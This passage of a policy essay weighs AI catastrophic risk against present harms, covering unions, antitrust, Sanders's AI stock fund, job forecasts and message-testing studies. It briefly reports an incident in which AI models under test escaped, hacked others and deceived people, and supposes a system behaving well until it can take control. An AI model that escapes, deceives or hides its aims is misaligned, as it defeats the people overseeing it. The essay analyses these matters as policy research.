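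Labor rights affect catastrophic risk most directly inside AI laboratories, where an engineer with a protected right to refuse unsafe work could decline to continue with a dangerous model. A nurse with a strong contract could refuse to use an untested diagnostic system, but her contract wouldn't cover the training run that produced it, because another company carried it out. Laboratory staff already have some leverage, but they don't always use it to promote caution. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped bring back Sam Altman after the board fired him.

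AI Now hopes unions will eventually use their power to change the direction of the whole AI industry, not only how employers use AI at work. That would reduce catastrophic risk more than any single contract, but unions would have to go well beyond the issues they usually bargain over.

Incident reporting is useful to both ethics critics and safety advocates, because a small failure can reveal the cause of a large one before it happens. A legal duty to report might help, since outsiders revealed several of the summer's hacks before OpenAI did. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in immediate danger. But companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a reporting rule also needs a monitoring rule.

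Liability works best for damage a company can afford to pay for, which includes most present harms but not extinction. Tech Policy Press notes that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, under a no-fault system, so victims do not have to prove that the company was careless. They still have to know whose system hurt them, and incident reports could help them find out.

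### Breaking up companies and letting them agree to slow down

AI Now wants governments to break up large technology companies, and its report welcomed the Justice Department's request that Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025, a judge refused to order the sale. But the trial supported AI Now's claim that AI start-ups depend on large technology companies, since OpenAI had offered to buy Chrome to reach more users.

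Whether a breakup makes a catastrophe more likely depends on where the court divides the company. If it splits one AI laboratory into two, each has to worry that the other will get ahead. In the earlier race example, a single owner of both laboratories chose to be careful, while two competing owners did not. If a court instead separates a laboratory from its parent's search engine or cloud business, the number of competing laboratories stays the same. Losing the parent's money could slow the laboratory down, but it might also lead the laboratory to rush out products to replace that money.

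Supporters of antitrust action can reply that a single private company in control of superintelligence would be a disaster of its own, even if the company were careful. It might also be too powerful for any government to regulate. That is a good reason not to rely on monopoly for safety, but a weaker reason to create more laboratories, because a licensing system or a pause could limit the race without putting one company in charge.

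Competition law could also hinder a voluntary slowdown. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay their best products looks a lot like one. A safety motive may not be a defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978.

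Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements that slow technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce smog, and the companies settled. AI companies could do something similar, such as agreeing to delay an expensive safety feature and calling the delay caution.

Antitrust law does conflict with safety agreements between AI companies, but the conflict is fairly easy to solve. Companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and obeying that law would not be an antitrust conspiracy. Congress could also allow specific safety agreements under a regulator's supervision. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have said they would favor slowing down if others did too, and either measure would let them show whether they meant it. Sanders's proposed pause would avoid the problem because it wouldn't depend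 on an agreement between competitors.

### Sanders's 50 percent stock tax

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in June 2026, would combine corporate breakups with public ownership. According to a summary of the bill, each AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would make a one-time transfer of half its stock to a public fund. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. One would represent labor and another would be an expert in AI safety.

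*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes the senator as saying that the American people must be able to "slow it down." The commissioners could try to do this through their votes as shareholders. With half the votes, they could block a decision but not force one through alone. Blocking matters more for catastrophic risk, because a veto is enough to stop a dangerous project.

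The bill might also weaken the race between AI companies. The fund would own half of every large American AI company, so it would gain nothing if one took customers from another. Its commissioners could vote to slow all the companies down together. That would be reasonable for a common owner, but it might conflict with the commissioners' legal duty to promote fair competition. Foreign companies outside the fund could continue without slowing down.

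The drawback is that the fund would make more money if the companies grew. It would pay out 5 percent of its value every year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American if all of it went to direct payments. Suppose the commissioners stopped a risky project and AI stocks fell by 40 percent. The payment would drop to about $600, and every American would have a reason to complain. The bill requires commissioners to promote financial solvency as well as public safety.

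Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a government with a stake in AI companies would want to remove regulations and encourage people to use AI whether or not that was wise. Norway's government fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and in their view this has made the country less willing to act on climate change rather than making the companies greener. Latitude Media reports that Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge similarly worries that a government might hesitate to enforce a rule if doing so would reduce the value of its own shares.

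In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend the tax, which they proposed before Sanders did. They stress that the public would get seats on company boards as well as money, and that the commission would have some independence from politicians, as the Federal Reserve does. They are much more worried about the voluntary deals that President Trump and Sam Altman have discussed, which would probably give the government a share of the profits without votes.

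Bearer-Friend and Polcz are right that the voluntary version is worse for safety. Even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026), so a small stake would give the government an interest in growth. But votes solve the problem only if commissioners are willing to vote for measures that reduce the fund's income. A law could make this easier by fixing the annual payment for several years, or by leaving safety decisions to an agency that owns no stock.

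Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax data centers' energy use and build a public AI model to compete with private ones. An energy tax makes computing more expensive, which should slow its growth a little. But a government that relied on the revenue would also lose money if AI development paused. Any policy that pays for schools or health care out of AI's success has this problem to some degree, and owning half the industry's stock is an extreme case.

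### What unions have done

American unions have talked about AI much more since 2025, mostly as a threat to jobs, pay and privacy. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" at a National Press Club event. At an April 2026 press conference with Sanders and other union presidents, she called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous," according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

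Her complaint about a reckless race sounds like AI-safety advocacy, but the federation's program is mainly about work. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists demands to limit workplace surveillance, require bargaining over new technology and strengthen antitrust enforcement. Neither that summary nor the AFT's long resolution mentions extinction or superintelligence. The AFT does oppose the unrestricted use of AI in war and wants to ban companion chatbots for children under 16.

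Unions also disagree with Sanders about data centers. After the June convention, Semafor's Eleanor Mueller told Shuler it sounded as if she would not support a moratorium, and Shuler answered, "No." She wanted companies to build data centers responsibly and with union labor, and worried that the jobs might otherwise go overseas. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that unions see construction as an opportunity for their members. Electricians who wire data centers have a direct interest in more being built, as shareholders do. Shuler was also skeptical of public stakes in AI companies, though Mueller had asked about Trump's version.

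Still, some unions have supported much stronger limits. The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute coordinated. *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies* reports that the declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a consensus that it is safe. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute in turn signed a letter on protecting workers that the Economic Policy Institute had organized with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others. Signing takes little effort, but the signatures show that union leaders and AI-safety advocates can work together without first agreeing on which danger matters more.

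Unions' biggest contribution to reducing catastrophic risk may have come from a fight that was mainly about other issues. In June 2025 the AFL-CIO and 29 national unions urged senators to drop a ban on state AI laws (TTD, *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*). The Senate removed it. The unions wanted to protect measures such as a Massachusetts bill to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But a broad ban could also have blocked state laws about the most advanced models, such as SB 53, which California passed a few months later. A year later the presidents of the AFT and the flight attendants' union responded ["Hard no"](#) to another federal bill to override state laws (AFT, *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*).

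### The 97 million jobs

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by Sanders's staff, estimated that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including those of 89 percent of fast food and counter workers, 64 percent of accountants and 40 percent of registered nurses. The staff gave ChatGPT the federal government's job descriptions, asked which tasks AI and automation could do, and based the estimate on its answers. People usually quote the total as 97 million.

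The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations, but their table lists a predicted loss of exactly 3,310,372 fast food and counter jobs. ChatGPT had no special information about what employers would do, and being able to automate a task doesn't mean the job will be eliminated. An accounting firm whose software did 64 percent of the work might keep its accountants and take on more clients.

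Muldowney (2025), who writes for the newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast, criticized the report from the AI-ethics side in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*. She complained that the staff had asked a chatbot instead of workers and had uncritically quoted job-loss estimates from Amodei, Elon Musk and the consulting firm McKinsey. But she supported many of the remedies, including a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots and doubling union membership. People can want all of these without believing the job-loss forecast, and none of them would limit what a laboratory may build.

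The forecast does require very capable AI. Weak AI can hurt workers too, since employers can use it to monitor them or as an excuse for layoffs. But AI can't permanently replace most accountants and half of all software developers unless it can do most of what they do. Sanders's staff wrote that software engineers were now creating their own replacements, "who in turn could create their own replacements." AI-safety advocates worry about this kind of self-improvement.

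Anyone who believes the jobs forecast has therefore accepted part of the argument about catastrophe, though not the parts about what goals AI will have or whether people can stop it. Muldowney rejects both the forecast and the catastrophe argument, which is consistent. Believing that AI will take 97 million jobs is harder to reconcile with dismissing superintelligence as an advertising slogan.

The forecast also depended partly on executives who later withdrew their predictions of mass job losses. According to Fortune (2026), Altman and Amodei had both done so by June, as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. They may have sincerely changed their minds, or they may have wanted to help the share price. Either way, a campaign that relies on executives' predictions can lose its best quotations when the executives withdraw them.

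### Could angry workers stop superintelligence?

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that workers who never think about extinction might do more to prevent it than AI-safety advocates can. They start from a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think that preventing small AI accidents could be a mistake because people may not support a ban on dangerous research until they have seen AI do serious harm. On this view, campaigners might do better to let accidents happen and then use them to win support for a ban.

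Sterri and Skjelbred find this morally doubtful and unreliable. A company can describe a small accident as a glitch that it has fixed, and a very large accident may come too late to be useful. A dangerous system might also behave well until it is strong enough to take control, so there might be no warning. The Hugging Face attack partly counters their argument, because it was a warning and helped lead to a bill to ban superintelligence. But OpenAI responded with a list of fixes, much as Sterri and Skjelbred would have predicted.

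They propose using unemployment instead. Their argument has four steps:

- AI quickly replaces large numbers of workers, or people come to expect that it will.
- Companies can't dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch.
- Unions, small businesses and other groups that would never join a campaign about extinction demand limits on AI.
- Workers in many countries face the same threat, so they can press their governments for an international ban.

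This account depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear gradually, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and conclude that in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as a basic income or taxes on AI.

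That would put them against almost everything unions ask for. Sanders's annual payment from AI stock would also reduce the pain, and so weaken the movement they hope for. They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious, but think it less objectionable than allowing accidents, because society normally lets companies replace workers with machines. They also warn that mass unemployment could bring an authoritarian government to power, increase the risk of war, or leave more skilled and angry people willing to misuse AI.

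It might also fail because unions would be unlikely to trust campaigners who had secretly helped to put their members out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some AI-safety advocates could speed up automation while others built alliances with unions, but doubt that anyone could keep this secret. A much better version of their idea would drop the plan to make things worse. AI-safety advocates could instead help unions protect workers now and ask for their support on superintelligence in return.

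Dangerous AI might also arrive before the job losses do. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that laboratories need investors, investors want revenue, and revenue requires products that replace workers, so automation should come first. This is plausible, but investors expecting later profits have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on companies that lose money. A laboratory can also build a dangerous system before most employers have learned to use the previous one. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

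### What has happened to jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred write that automation is arguably already under way, but that businesses have been quite slow to adopt AI, even though the best models can partly automate much office work. Their strategy needs a sudden shock, which has not happened yet.

Sanders's staff also collected figures from companies, which are better evidence than ChatGPT's predictions. Amazon laid off 27,000 people between 2022 and October 2025, and told its staff that it expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce. Walmart cut 70,000 jobs in five years while its revenue grew by $150 billion. Neither figure shows how many of those jobs AI replaced, and Walmart's five years began well before ChatGPT came out. The cuts total 97,000 jobs, a thousandth of 97 million. These are only two companies, and more cuts may follow. In a World Economic Forum survey, 40 percent of corporations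 planned to reduce their workforce because of AI, though they may not carry out those plans.

The staff also warned that AI could keep companies from creating jobs they otherwise would have. That kind of loss would be harder to organize around than a factory closure, which leaves hundreds of people who know one another, blame the same employer and may already belong to a union. A graduate who sends out two hundred applications and gets no job has no coworkers to strike with and can't easily tell whether AI was the reason.

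## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Many AI-ethics critics say that extinction warnings take attention away from present harms that already get little news coverage, such as graduates being unable to find a first job. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that the warnings distract from the harms of data centers and the use of AI in war. This complaint differs from the claim that the warnings are advertising, because even a sincere and accurate warning could crowd out other subjects.

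The distraction claim can mean at least three things:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, surveillance or lost jobs.
- News outlets and legislatures give present harms less space and time.
- Donors and researchers move from present harms to extinction.

Extinction warnings could shift one group's attention without shifting another's. Voters might worry about facial recognition as much as ever while a legislative committee holds a hearing on superintelligence instead of one on facial recognition. Voter surveys and counts of hearings therefore can't substitute for each other.

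### Three experiments on what people worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings make individuals less concerned about present harms. They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

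Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and another about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

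If extinction warnings distract individuals from immediate harms, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated these harms lower. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

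| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

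Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is significant. The seventh, a 0.42-point fall in Study 2, just missed significance after the correction. Study 3 used the same question with more people and did not find a fall. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely among Americans. Study 3 included no Britons, so it can't show whether they accounted for the fall in Study 2.

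Participants evidently took in the extinction headlines, which raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Even so, participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is odd, because the question was about what a catastrophe would do if it happened. Some may have let doubts about whether it would happen affect their answers, which makes the impact ratings harder to interpret.

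The exposures were brief, and participants didn't have to choose between dangers because they could rate every one a nine. The samples were balanced for ideology, so they don't single out progressives. All three studies took place two years before the Hugging Face attack. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones, which is a slightly weaker claim than the article's title makes.

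### Why critics say the experiments miss the point

Critics are complaining about what institutions do over several years, and few ever claimed that five headlines would make a reader stop caring about bias. A Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject, while a survey participant can care about several. Roytburg and Miller describe the worry as one about limited talent, funding and attention. They call the feared result "deferred justice," in which people already suffering harm have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative future risk.

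*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) suggests how extinction warnings could draw attention from present harms without changing voters' views. It argues that narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do, and that people who fear extinction push for technical research on alignment and for global containment. An official who thinks of AI risk only in those terms might never ask whether a welfare office should use software to accuse claimants of fraud, because neither remedy addresses that question. This is plausible, but a study of narratives can't establish how often officials overlook a harm for this reason.

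The critics are right that Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether extinction warnings distract institutions from present harms. But the critics need evidence that this happens, and most of them have only asserted it.

### What the distraction argument assumes

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table below. The second is that talk with those effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the disagreement is over whether they are true.

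| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' answer | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear | Investment kept growing, which doesn't separate the two explanations |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives did so in tobacco and energy too, usually by playing down risks | Unions, senators and researchers who resigned are also prominent |
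| Companies steer discussion toward future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies often respond to present harms that hurt their brands | OpenAI's leaders began to describe AI as entering a frightening phase |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | Sanders and Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence |

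The claims about all four effects are empirical and causal. For example, the warnings must have caused investment to rise, not just preceded the rise. The second premise is also empirical, though it looks like a matter of logic. It assumes that attention to extinction comes at the expense of other AI problems, but that attention might instead come from unrelated topics, such as sports or the weather. Concern about one AI danger could also make people more interested in the others.

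Saying that extinction warnings "distract" from present harms implies that the warnings don't deserve the attention they take. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may accept a loss of attention to present harms that someone who thinks it is a fantasy would find outrageous.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritize removing biased and toxic text from training data, which might be useless to someone worried about a rogue superintelligence. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. They also wrote before the events of 2026, so their answers on companies and politicians are out of date.

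### What the news covered

A count of articles can support either side. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about AI in a year, 50 on present harms and 5 on extinction. Two years later it runs 400, with 120 on present harms and 80 on extinction. Its coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but has fallen from 50 to 30 percent of its AI articles. To tell whether extinction warnings drew attention from present harms, one would also need to know what the paper would have published without the warnings.

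*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a large increase in AI coverage after November 2022, so almost any AI-related subject probably got more space than before. The share of coverage about danger also grew.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked at which dangers of AI the news covered. They collected articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified 12,385 that reported a negative effect of AI and sorted those effects into seven categories. Of the American articles, 37.3 percent covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31.1 percent malicious use, 20.2 percent discrimination or toxic content, and 20.0 percent safety, failures and limitations. That last category includes extinction but also ordinary malfunctions, so extinction's share was presumably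 lower.

In their safety coverage, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about AI that was incapable or unreliable, such as a chatbot with crude guardrails, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and the end of humanity. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with quotations but don't count how often each theme appeared. If this contrast holds, extinction was not crowding out present harms in the outlets that progressives were most likely to read. The sample leaves out paywalled articles, which make up much of what some of those readers see.

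Other studies mostly agree. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term ones. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covered 27 countries, ranked existential risks fifth of six categories, above only environmental harm. People who campaign about data centers' water and power use therefore have some reason to feel overlooked.

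Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the moral of each news story about AI in four regions. The morals most typical of North America included risk and skepticism, but also exploitation, greed and bias, which are close to the concerns of AI-ethics critics. The models judged about 33 percent of North American articles on AI to be negative, compared with 41 percent of the region's articles on other subjects, so not all of this negativity is specific to AI.

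The studies by Allaham and colleagues and by Piper and Pearman cover articles only through the fall of 2024, two years before the biggest wave of extinction coverage. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complained that reporters had spent weeks in September 2026 on the end of humanity when they should have been covering the rushed adoption of "undercooked AI." Bode may be right about that month, but this is one journalist's impression, and the two studies are too early to test it.

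The public does not seem to have forgotten its other complaints about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before extinction became a mainstream subject. In November, after two months of that debate, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. The margins might have been even larger without the extinction debate, but Lennard's fear that people would ignore data centers did not come true, though no ballot measure tested whether they were ignoring AI in war.

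### Laws, searches and grants after the 2023 warnings

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a late-2023 check of what had happened since that spring's warnings. That check is now mainly of historical interest, but it looked at institutions directly, which few people on either side had done.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, dealt with bias, fraud and displaced workers as well as larger dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, much as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution.

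The check also compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for 14 subjects on the ethics side. When searches for existential risk rose, searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise too, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell slightly. For the other ten, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The estimates assume that nothing unmeasured drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

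Grants to some ethics groups grew. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, and in August 2023 it gave a three-year grant of $1.33 million, raising its annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without setting a deadline. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on its August grants before the extinction statement came out in May. The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they can't show what donors would otherwise have given or how they reacted to the warnings of 2026.

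The best figures on expertise come from Roytburg and Miller, who classed 2,874 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. More authors wrote only about safety (9,634) than only about ethics (7,264). "Safety" here includes work on making ordinary systems reliable, so not all of these researchers are worried about extinction. The totals also don't show where the safety researchers came from. AI safety took researchers from AI ethics only if they would otherwise have worked on problems such as biased hiring software, rather than in another field such as physics.

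Legislation since then gives mixed evidence of distraction. Sanders's September ban on superintelligence looks like a case of it when read alone, because it leaves out the jobs and electricity costs covered in his March bill. But he and Casar were also addressing economic harm in separate bills. A better test would be whether the ban reduces the time that they and Congress spend on those bills.

### The danger from flawed systems

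Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* appeared in Jacobin on September 24, 2026, just after the magazine printed Seymour's attack on extinction warnings and Phillips's defense of taking them seriously. Marcetic accepts that people should worry about rogue agents and superintelligence, but thinks the debate overlooks the terrible damage AI can already do because it makes mistakes and people use it anyway.

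The main example is a near miss reported by CNN, one of whose sources said that AI "almost started a war." In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented the claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept and board the ship, and planes had taken off when officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

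Marcetic also describes an American strike that killed scores of schoolgirls in Iran. Military staff had reportedly cut the work of choosing targets from hours to a few minutes by giving the intelligence to Maven, an AI tool made by Palantir, and had assumed that it would flag any errors, but it did not. The article then describes less violent harms, such as students graduating without having learned their subject because they let chatbots do their assignments.

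The ship example makes it hard to separate present harms from catastrophic risk. The chatbot's error had already happened, but any resulting war between the United States and China could have become nuclear and killed millions of people. That would be an AI catastrophe even without a superintelligence or a machine with its own goals. Marcetic has therefore found a neglected route to catastrophe, which is a reason to widen the debate about catastrophic risk rather than drop it.

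The article is less convincing as evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. CNN published its story on September 18, in the middle of the extinction debate, so the debate did not keep the story out of the news. CNN attributed the incident to young analysts' trust in AI and to the Pentagon's aggressive adoption of it under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Extinction warnings could have contributed by making AI seem more capable than it was, as critics of hype would expect, but they could also have made officers more wary of it.

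Some critics go further than Marcetic and argue that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and gullibility, so correcting those failings would leave little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people can work on both, and that humanity might get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence. The two problems need different remedies. A rule that an officer must check the original evidence before acting on a chatbot's report would probably have kept the planes on the ground, but it would do much less against a system that could fake the evidence.

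## Whether anti-corporate messages about AI catastrophe persuade progressives

People who use an anti-corporate frame generally hope that progressives who would ignore a warning about rogue machines will listen to one about reckless companies. Since 2025, campaigners and pollsters in the United States have tested several parts of this idea. They have asked people to choose between messages, watched them react to scripts, and measured which videos win support for a party. These tests measure different things, because people can like a message without believing it, or believe it without voting on it.

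### Eighteen messages in competition

On October 20 and 21, 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI risk, surveyed 1,063 Americans. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

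This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple score for a message is:

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions with four messages per question, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,543 times. If, hypothetically, participants called one message best 1,100 times and worst 700 times, its score would be (1,100 − 700) / 3,543 = 0.11. A message called best every time it appeared would score 1, and one called worst every time would score −1. Because every question produces one best and one worst, the 18 scores must average about zero, so some messages must do badly even if participants liked them all.

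Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children got the most consistent scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. Without one unpopular message, which began, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real," the mental health theme would have averaged zero.

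Age made some difference. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and those aged 65 and over to messages about children and jobs. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The main political difference Trippenbach and colleagues describe is that messages about weapons appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

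Inequality is the closest of the six themes to an anti-corporate frame, so its poor score suggests that messages about oligarchs may also do poorly. This evidence is indirect, because messages about inequality or jobs may or may not accuse companies of wrongdoing.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages failed: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. They also discuss an exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They answer that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If this explanation is right, a real AI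 disaster, or even a near miss, could make extinction warnings more effective than they were in October 2025.

### Why a ranking doesn't measure persuasion

Participants had to pick the best and worst of the four messages on the screen. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of them therefore affects the scores the same way as someone who would never sign anything, if both make the same picks. The test also had no control group and did not measure what participants believed or did afterward. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public," but the ranking shows only that Americans would rather hear about jobs, not that an extinction warning leaves them unmoved or puts them off.

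People can answer very differently when they don't have to choose between dangers. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed voters on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, about when an AI company should face major fines. Seventy percent supported fines if its product convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent if its system went rogue and shut down a power plant. These voters took a rogue system about as seriously as harm to a child, though a power plant shutdown is far less severe than extinction.

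Jobs, the theme that ranked highest, may also have less political force than its score suggests. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Sterri and Skjelbred, who hoped unemployment would produce a movement against superintelligence, worried about this reaction.

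Each message had a single theme, so the test included no linked message. The foundation's earlier research gives some idea of who might like one. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and sorted them into 20 groups by their attitudes. The group it calls World Guardians is fairly affluent, slightly older than average and socially progressive, and its members vote and sign petitions. Sixty percent of them thought AI was regulated too little, a larger share than in any other group. They worried about AI making decisions in war and expected it to worsen climate change. They saw existential risk from AI mainly as an addition to dangers they already worried about, which is roughly how a linked message presents it.

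The foundation also identified a group of well-educated AI users who fear for their own jobs, and some of them blamed capitalism without prompting from a campaigner. "A capitalist system cannot run without the exploitation of free or cheap labor," one from Florida told a focus group. Another, from Illinois, complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only dollar signs. Both were talking about who gets the money, not about losing control of a machine.

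### Dial tests with liberals and conservatives

In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a message, which lets researchers see which sentence won or lost the audience. Engagious, a firm that tests messages this way, ran two rounds in the summer of 2026, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. It held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that worked with men and women of both ideologies. It presented its subjects in this order:

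1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model escaped, hacked others and deceived people.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Six government measures, needed because companies were not taking safety seriously.

This is a linked message, and its last step puts some blame on companies. It comes closest to a test of Sanders's March argument on a left-leaning audience, and liberals responded well to it.

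The first version, in July, used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that AI could be catastrophic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Critics such as Seymour and Bender, who regard such warnings as a sales pitch, might have expected liberals to be more suspicious. Engagious doesn't explain the difference, but liberals may have heard the warnings as an admission of guilt.

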